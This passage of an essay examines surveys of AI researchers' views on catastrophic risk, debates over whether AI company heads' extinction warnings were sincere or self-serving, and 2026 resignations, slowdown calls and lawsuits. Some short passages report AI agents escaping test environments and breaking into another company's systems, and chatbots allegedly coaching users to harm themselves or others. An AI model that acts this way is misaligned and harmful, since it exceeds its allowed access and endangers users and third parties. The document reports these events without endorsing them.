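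The company heads' warnings in 2023 can't have caused a rise that was over by 2022. While support was growing, researchers heard the case mostly from other researchers, as in Russell's work and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That fits the idea that researchers listen to their peers, but AI was also improving quickly, and the surveys did not ask respondents for their reasons. The surveys also did not follow the same individuals. Half of the respondents in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for about five years or less, so part of the change may have come from newcomers with different opinions rather than from researchers changing their minds.

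Researchers' views may have shifted somewhat after 2022 even though the line is flat, because their answers were relative to the priority safety had at the time. If companies and universities gave safety more priority in 2023 than in 2022, a researcher who still answered "more" wanted a higher level than before.

### Estimates of the danger

AI Impacts also asked researchers to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the group added a more direct question about the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

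| Estimate | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, average | – | 14% | 9% |
| Chance of extinction or disempowerment, median | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of extinction or disempowerment, average | Not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% |

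Researchers clearly could change their minds quickly. Their forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the last two surveys, after shifting by only one year in the previous six years. Hinton and Bengio had also come to expect it sooner. Both went on to conclude that the danger was greater than they had thought, but their colleagues as a group did not.

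Averages are more sensitive to shifts in opinion than medians, which can stay the same because many people answer in round numbers such as 5% or 10%. Only 149 people answered the direct question about extinction in 2022, but given how much their answers varied, that is enough to make a rise of more than about four points in the average unlikely. In AI Impacts' second version of the question, about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, the average fell from 20.5% to 19.4%.

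The figure in the third row fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. These falls probably don't reflect a backlash against the new messengers, because a real loss of concern should also have lowered the answers about extinction, which hardly moved. The wider choice of conferences in 2023 probably doesn't explain them either, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from NeurIPS and ICML held very similar views to everyone else, at least where they checked.

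Some researchers had become much more pessimistic before 2023. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the share of researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The change is less striking over a longer period. A decade earlier, the most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, a group of only 29 people, had given existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%.

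The 2023 signatories may still have changed what researchers were willing to say in public, as the Center for AI Safety had hoped, but an anonymous survey can't detect that.

The pause letter does not seem to have persuaded many researchers. About seven months after it came out, AI Impacts asked researchers which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed, including 5% who chose "much slower". Another 27% chose the current speed and 38% a faster one. Some who wanted slower progress may not have wanted a halt, so well under a third of the field probably supported the letter's demands.

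### After 2023

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. At the end of October 2025 the group described the results as "coming soon", but it does not appear to have published them, which leaves a gap in the series while the messengers were changing again.

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned the same people twice, which AI Impacts could not do. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked a panel how large an impact AI would have by 2040. On its ten-point scale, 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and that nearly three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer. But the panel includes economists and policy researchers,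 and the scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether it will do harm. More than half of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States to be positive.

There are signs of a larger shift since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress, but the two figures may not be comparable because the older question was about AI progress in general and had no option to stop. A researcher may want frontier companies to slow down while hoping that the rest of the field speeds up.

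### Which institutions did researchers trust?

Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers how much they trusted organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests. Each researcher rated five organisations chosen at random, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust). A survey the year before had asked 2,000 American adults similar questions.

| Organisation | Researchers, 2019 | American public, 2018 |
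| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific associations such as the AAAI | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| An intergovernmental research body similar to CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 1.44 (as an example of a non-profit) |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | – |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| US military | 0.73 (researchers in the US only) | 1.56 |
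| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Researchers trusted scientific and international bodies much more than companies. OpenAI scored halfway between "not too much" trust and "a fair amount". This suggests that researchers would have been more inclined to believe a warning from a scientific association than one from the head of OpenAI. However, the question was about what an organisation would do with power over AI, and a researcher might distrust a company's plans while believing what its head says about the technology.

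Distrust of a company does not necessarily extend to its scientists. Researchers trusted Facebook less than any other American company on the list, but LeCun, who worked there, remained one of the most prominent critics of the warnings. The ratings also date from 2019, when OpenAI had only just stopped being a pure non-profit and Anthropic did not exist.

Later evidence suggests that unease about companies persisted. In a mid-2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, a majority of researchers agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Two thirds also thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects in the real world. Neither result shows whether researchers thought Altman or Amodei was exaggerating the danger. Someone who resents the industry's power could dismiss its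 warnings as marketing or take them as another reason to restrain it.

In October 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Two of the three deep learning laureates had signed a statement about extinction five months earlier, but most respondents thought the concerns were largely due to misunderstandings. About 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". Another 29% chose "somewhat", and only 16% chose one of the two lowest answers.

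The question did not specify whose concerns it meant. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public. If so, the result resembles Ng and Littman's complaints in 2015 about fears of machines waking up. A researcher can believe that most people are afraid for bad reasons and that there are also good reasons to be afraid. Grace and colleagues give no earlier figure, so we can't tell whether the new messengers made concern look better informed.

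### A 5% risk and a 3% worry

The London survey seems to contradict AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues invited nearly 100,000 researchers with AI papers on the preprint server arXiv and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024, publishing this analysis in March 2026. They asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted about 3,700 answers into some 50 categories. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Hype accounted for 5.1% of answers and existential risk for only 3.4%.

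It is easy to confuse these percentages with the 5% from AI Impacts, but one is a share of people and the other is a probability. A median of 5% means that half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or higher. The questions also measure different things:

| Survey | Result | What the question measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Median estimate of 5% | How likely extinction or disempowerment is |
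| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3.4% named existential risk | Which single worry comes first |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 70% wanted more priority for safety | Whether society is doing enough |
| Field, 2025 | More than three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned | Whether catastrophic risk deserves the field's attention |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 9% thought the risks outweigh the benefits | How AI's good and bad effects compare |

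One person could hold the majority view in every row. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI eventually causes extinction and be certain that it is already spreading false information. They may well name misinformation as their main worry, because it is happening now. They could also agree with the statement in Field's survey, want more safety research and still expect AI to do more good than harm. A 5% chance of extinction is extremely high compared with the risk from any other technology, but a researcher who gives that estimate still thinks extinction is unlikely.

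The two surveys' results are closer when their questions are more alike. AI Impacts asked 1,345 people how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, ahead of the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Disinformation was also among the three harms that researchers most often picked from a list in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. After reading a summary of Russell's argument, 54% of AI Impacts' respondents called the alignment problem very important or one of the most important problems in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

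The 3.4% also depends on how the London team drew its categories. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. One answer in the disempowerment category was about people losing their agency as AI becomes more capable, which AI Impacts' question about extinction would also have covered. Existential risk and these four categories add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. That would put the combined group slightly above malicious use. But merging misuse, malicious use, overuse and uncritical use in the same way would give almost a quarter of the answers.

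O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives in the media and in policy. The figure shows that the most famous messengers were not describing most researchers' main worry, but it is not evidence that researchers think the risk is negligible, because they could name only one concern in answer to the open question.

Respondents' main worries varied with their expectations about the technology. About half of the London respondents thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Of these, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable, and 2% worried most about hype, compared with 10%. Researchers at companies named hype more often than those at universities (7% against 4%), which would be surprising if they had adopted their employers' view of the future.

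O'Donovan and colleagues summarise two other surveys that help explain why such different results can coexist. In a 2025 study, Luye Bao and two co-authors sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they perceived AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public. Only 10% of the scientists were sceptical of AI. In AI Impacts' survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad future. Many researchers therefore agree in part with both the optimistic messengers and the alarmed ones.

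In the other survey, of 475 AAAI members, 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Many researchers thus disagreed with a forecast that made the warnings of 2023 seem urgent. But 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing general intelligence directly, so researchers could favour caution without accepting the companies' timetable.

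A study from late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced much more alarming figures. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Anonymity is useful here because the experts can't tell whether an argument comes from a laureate or a student. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments take no new precautions. They held AI developers and governments most responsible for preventing such catastrophes.

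Here a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. A severe cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without threatening humanity's survival, so the experts' 10% does not conflict with the 5% from AI Impacts. The panel also included lawyers, policy researchers and people who work on AI safety. The study does not show what the panelists believed before 2023.

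### The survey-taker as a messenger

A survey about extinction also sends the message that extinction is a reasonable thing to ask about. In 2023, AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, to take its survey. He read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Dietterich did not oppose safety research; he had helped to present the mild open letter of 2015 to the field and had received one of the grants that Musk paid for. He liked some of the questions, but he wanted a careful analysis of each risk rather than a poll about how much to worry.

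Dietterich objected in particular to questions that made respondents assume high-level machine intelligence will exist. This is a fair criticism of the question about good and bad outcomes, which gave respondents no way to express doubt that such machines are possible. But the direct question about extinction did not include that assumption, and the median answer was also 5%.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how that would happen. AI Impacts partly agrees, saying it is unclear how much of the probability respondents gave to literal extinction and how much to other disasters. In a study on question wording that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question came with examples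 of very unlikely events. Nobody has shown that AI researchers would react as strongly, but the result is a good reason to treat the 5% as a sign of concern rather than a measurement.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Critics had also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funders support effective altruism. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

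People like Dietterich may skip the survey and leave it to those who are already afraid. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. In 2024 it also asked people who declined why they did so. Only 12 answered, and two mentioned not wanting to encourage what such research might lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. This tiny poll suggests that roughly a tenth of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions, though AI Impacts thinks even that is unlikely.

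About 85% of the people contacted in 2023 did not take part. If a tenth of these non-respondents were objectors who would all have put the risk at zero, they would make up 8.5% of everyone contacted. If the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the median for the whole group would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of those who did respond, which according to AI Impacts is still 5%. The median was also 5% among people who had given the subject little or no thought, so enthusiasts for AI safety were not responsible for the figure.

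Estimates are much higher in a sample that does attract worried people. The audience for Soares's talk at Harvard answered an adapted version of the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that even before he spoke, their average estimate was about 50%, three times that of the researchers.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people ignore survey invitations, and criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She was right that senior people responded less. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those in industry were 61% as likely. The lower response rates probably had little effect on the estimates of extinction risk, since the median was 5% among both academics and industry researchers.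 Leaving out the ethics conferences is a more serious problem for a survey presented as showing what the field worries about.

In 2022 AI Impacts came close to testing whether the organisation named on a survey invitation affects how many researchers respond. It sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and some with no logo. Before any reminders, between 8% and 9% of people responded to each combination. This was not a proper experiment, because Grace was trying to raise the response rate and changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. Still, she would probably have noticed if a famous university attracted many more researchers than an institute known for predicting doom. However, the response rates only show whether researchers were willing to fill in a survey, which is a much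 smaller step than accepting an argument.

O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the London survey, study science and technology as social scientists, and they criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as people with special access to the future. Grace in turn criticised their response rate, which she put at 4% and they reported as 7.6%. Both numbers are correct, because about 7,600 people (7.6% of those invited) started the survey, but the team analysed only the 4,260 responses that were complete and had the respondent's consent. Counting everyone who reached the end, the rates are about 5% for the London survey and 14% for AI Impacts, so researchers with strong opinions could distort the London results more.

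## Were company leaders believed when they warned about their own products?

None of these surveys asked researchers whether they believed Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Some prominent researchers said publicly that they did not, and usually attributed the warnings to the companies' self-interest. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who had left Baidu and now ran an AI investment fund, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. The same month LeCun, then at Meta, accused the three company heads by name of "massive corporate lobbying" aimed at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. Hassabis replied that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said.

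AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, published a fuller version of the charge in April 2026. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with a December 1953 meeting where American cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead "shift attention towards potential threats", which makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and lets the companies claim that only they can control what they have built.

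The critics describe three motives, and a company head could have any one of them without the others. The first is to advertise to customers and investors, who may reason that a machine able to end the world must be worth paying for. The second is to distract journalists and politicians, which works only if talk of future dangers crowds out talk of present ones. The third is to get favourable rules. A company has to lobby for those, so its positions on actual bills should reveal this motive.

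### Advertising

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected what leaders of the companies that profit most from AI had said about its risks. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and Musk was the only current head of one who had said explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. If frightening people helped sell AI, more of these leaders should have been doing it.

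| Company | Leader | Position on catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Had never worried about AI, and compared it to a microwave oven (2023) |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, founder | Thought the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" (2018) |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | "Not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast (2023) |
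| Apple | Tim Cook | Called for regulation but did not answer a question about extinction (2023) |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Named loss of control as a possible downside (2023) |
| TSMC | C. C. Wei | Lovely found no statement |
| Tesla | Elon Musk | Had warned for a decade |

Four of these eight people dismissed the danger or nearly did, and two avoided the subject. Some of the statements are weak evidence, since Zuckerberg's was eight years old by then and Nadella was talking about the arrival of human-level AI rather than extinction. Even so, the tally doesn't fit well with the idea that the big technology firms promote fear of extinction for profit. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out, while Huang was telling people there was nothing to fear.

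The tally is much weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike Nvidia and Apple, which already sold chips and phones, they were young companies without profits that had to persuade investors that a machine nobody had built would change the world. Lovely, who thinks most of the founders are sincere, conceded that OpenAI had probably benefited most from the hype, though he guessed that Altman had believed his own warnings in 2015. An employee of one of the companies told Lovely that, judging by many private conversations, the founders' concern was usually genuine. This testimony is useful, but the employee is anonymous and may be biased in favor of their boss.

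Altman's statements changed as OpenAI grew. In February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he signed the extinction statement, but that November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction, and the only drawback it specified was upheaval in the labour market. When a Fox News interviewer asked him about AI taking over, he answered that society already knows how to live with institutions far more capable than any one person.

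Altman gave up his warnings just as he was raising the largest sums, which counts only against the crudest version of the charge, that warnings are always good advertising. He or his advisers may have decided that fear was bad for business. Fear could have helped when the laboratory was unknown and needed money and recruits, then become a nuisance once it had customers. Altman could also have been sincere and softened his tone to satisfy lawyers and investors, or he could have changed his mind.

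Amodei moved the other way. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay about how good a future with AI could be, partly to correct his reputation as a "doomer". By September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. In January 2026 he published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for the remedies than for the warnings. Quartz wrote that the essay also read as "a positioning statement".

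The timing fits that suspicion, because Anthropic raised its $30 billion the following month. But investors presumably take more than a few weeks to agree to invest that much, and Amodei had been writing about AI accidents since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, five years before he had a company to promote. The claim that "they stop warning once they have the money" does not describe him, whatever his reasons for warning.

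A wish to advertise explains Hassabis's warnings poorly, because he had the least need to do so. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014 and pays for its research, so he did not have to raise money from outside investors. He signed the extinction statement anyway, and in July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the chance of catastrophe was "definitely non-zero". His statements have been milder than Amodei's, however, and he may still want to impress Google's management.

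LeCun questioned the company heads' honesty in 2023, but he seems to have dropped that charge since. By October 2026 he had left Meta and founded his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports him calling the executives' talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He also called Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warning. LeCun now believed the warning even less than he had in 2023, but he thought better of the motive behind it.

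### Distraction

Kayser-Bril's evidence that the warnings were a distraction is mostly a sequence of events. An American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, its main AI law, Musk and others called for a moratorium, but none of the executives among them observed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. He adds that Musk had used the trick before, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed railway in California.

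This order of events is consistent with distraction having worked, but politicians could have started talking about extinction solely because ChatGPT came out and two of the founders of deep learning changed their minds between 2021 and 2023. Kayser-Bril also wrongly credits the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not organise it. Neither of them endorsed the moratorium. The charge of duplicity fits Musk better, since he signed the pause letter while setting up an AI company.

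Lawmakers still addressed present harms despite the talk of extinction. The AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 regulates the use of AI in hiring, credit and policing, and it also places duties on the makers of the most capable models. Its rules on discrimination might have been stricter if nobody had mentioned extinction, but no one can check this.

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. A company head who wanted to distract people from present harms would presumably avoid warning about one so near. The warning may also have helped sell AI to employers, however.

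More recent lawsuits also count against the claim that warnings about future AI distract from present harms. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, including information that ChatGPT had allegedly given to school shooters. In September Florida asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that these are aligned with human values. These officials used present harms as grounds for restricting future systems. Survey experiments on the public have also not found that concern about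 present harms and concern about future AI displace each other. Kayser-Bril admits that executives probably never agreed on a strategy and simply noticed that the story worked, a weaker claim that is much harder to test.

### Favourable rules

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. A rich company can afford to apply for a licence more easily than a start-up or a university, so Ng had some reason to be suspicious. Nobody could check whether OpenAI really wanted strict rules until a legislature proposed some.

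California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or comparable damage. Ng and LeCun campaigned against the bill, arguing that it would discourage companies from releasing open models.

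OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. If Ng was right about the motive, OpenAI should have welcomed the bill, because OpenAI kept its best models closed and the bill threatened the open models that competed with them. Anthropic first asked for changes and then wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill. More than a hundred current and former employees of frontier companies also supported it in an open letter, some of them against their employer's position. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

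OpenAI's position makes it unlikely that Altman was warning about extinction to get strict rules that would shut out competitors. The company could still have benefited in a subtler way, because asking for regulation in general while opposing each actual proposal can earn a company a reputation for responsibility. Altman's later testimony fits this pattern. In May 2025 he told senators that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a model, which is hard to reconcile with the licences he had proposed two years earlier. He may have changed his mind about licensing, as many people did. Either way, a company's lobbying is only indirect evidence of why its head talks about extinction.

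The charge fits Anthropic better, since it has supported rules more consistently. In the January 2026 essay, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation". California already had such a law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

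SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety policy of this kind, and more from competitors that had disclosed less. But the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they bind Anthropic and its richest competitors and leave small companies mostly alone. A company trying to keep newcomers out would want the opposite. By June 2026 Amodei was complaining that politics moved too slowly, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared it to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

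Most of the industry's lobbying seems to have opposed regulation, and reassurance helps that cause more than alarm does. Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car* quotes Bengio as saying in 2024 that the big technology lobbies, including those of companies developing frontier AI, were pushing governments, researchers and investors "towards rejecting any kind of governance intervention".

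Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, saw this possibility in 2018. Tobacco companies had paid people to cast doubt on the harm from smoking, and oil companies had done the same with climate change. Baum argued that AI companies could use doubts about superintelligence in the same way, because the profits at stake were so large. He thought the scepticism of the time was mostly honest. Kayser-Bril draws the opposite lesson from tobacco executives, and each may be right about different companies.

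The argument also applies to individual critics. When LeCun accused the company heads of lobbying, he worked for a company that released open models and later opposed SB 1047. Ng invested in start-ups that could build on such models. A listener who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should discount LeCun's and Ng's reassurances for similar reasons, and Huang's most of all. The listener would then have to rely on the arguments and on the testimony of people who lost something by speaking.

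### Warnings with a price

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that the risks ranged from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from talking about these risks. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and not retaliate against people who go public when other routes have failed. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

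One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left it that spring. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after a public outcry, so he kept the shares, but his willingness to lose them is still good evidence that he was sincere. The other signatories mostly risked less, and six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their anonymity makes their testimony harder to assess, but it also suggests that they thought speaking out would endanger their careers. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

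The resignations of 2026 drew far more attention. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, so he had helped build the systems he was warning about. His post had 104 million views within a day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026).

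Stanciuc explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it a sham. Researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies making such a decision on their own. People who resign usually keep the shares they have already earned, so he probably gave up future income and a career more than existing wealth.

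Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans. He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

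Hubinger's number is one person's judgement, and someone who chooses to lead alignment research is likely to be more worried than the average researcher. His remark about the missing plan is more informative, because an employee who wanted to advertise Anthropic would say that the danger is great and that the company knows how to handle it. Hubinger said the danger is great but denied that Anthropic knows how to handle it. His candour might help the company recruit other worried researchers, but it is hard to see how it would attract customers.

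Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown in a 3,800-word essay. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports his main demand, that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. Amodei also wanted independent auditors to check the companies' safety standards. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. This went much further than the statement that the heads of the three leading companies had signed in 2023. Huang, who still ran Nvidia, gave the opposite advice that week. "Run as fast as you can", he said at a conference where Amodei also spoke, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

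OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models that month, and a spokesman said it would not resume until there were more safeguards. A pause is expensive, so it is better evidence of concern than an essay saying that everyone should slow down, which costs a company very little. But OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and Florida had just asked a court to restrain OpenAI. The company may have been more afraid of the courts and further accidents than of extinction.

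David Robinson's resignation concerned those accidents. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that the companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), he argued mainly that OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

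Robinson's complaint is easier for a sceptic to accept than Coxon's because it does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence. LeCun, who had "zero concerns" about the escaped agents, partly agreed with it. He called the test environments they had escaped from "leaky and horribly designed", and thought many AI laboratories did not understand cybersecurity. But he considered the failures "totally preventable" engineering mistakes, while Robinson thought OpenAI's way of working would keep producing them.

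On 8 October Bengio went further than the critics inside either company and urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. At a meeting in Copenhagen earlier in 2026, he had described companies racing "even when they're led by people with goodwill", because those that hold back will disappear (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*). If he is right, Amodei's sincerity would make little difference to whether his company races. One objection to Bengio's advice is that if all the worried employees leave a company, the unworried ones will run it. Hubinger stayed, and he could agree with Bengio about the size of the danger but disagree about whether to leave.

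Little is known about how ordinary machine learning researchers reacted. Nobody seems to have polled them about Coxon or Robinson, and the figure of 104 million views doesn't measure how many people believed what they read. The few available reactions come from people who already had strong opinions. In July 2026, before either resignation, senior employees of several leading laboratories had signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and had asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, so Coxon's description of the race did not surprise them. Forlini also mentions a *Financial Times* report that some staff at the companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. The report suggests that their fear was real, but it can't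 show that the fear is justified. LeCun, in the same interview, blamed "paranoia" for poor decisions by people in AI laboratories who follow effective altruism, a movement that was an early funder of work on AI risk.

### Company heads' words in court

By the autumn of 2026, the company heads' statements had become a legal problem. Six days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under antitrust law. They accept that any one company may slow its own work for safety. But they allege that competitors agreed to slow down together, which leaves customers with a worse product for their money, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and written that it would help if the US government mediated talks between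 the companies, or at least enabled them.

The case also suggests a possible self-interested motive for Amodei's call for a slowdown. If every company slows down, they all save on research and the leader keeps its lead. However, a company that only wanted those savings would have had good reason to arrange the slowdown privately, and Amodei published his proposal where antitrust lawyers could read it.

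On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued from the other direction. They asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

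- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that could slip out of their makers' control

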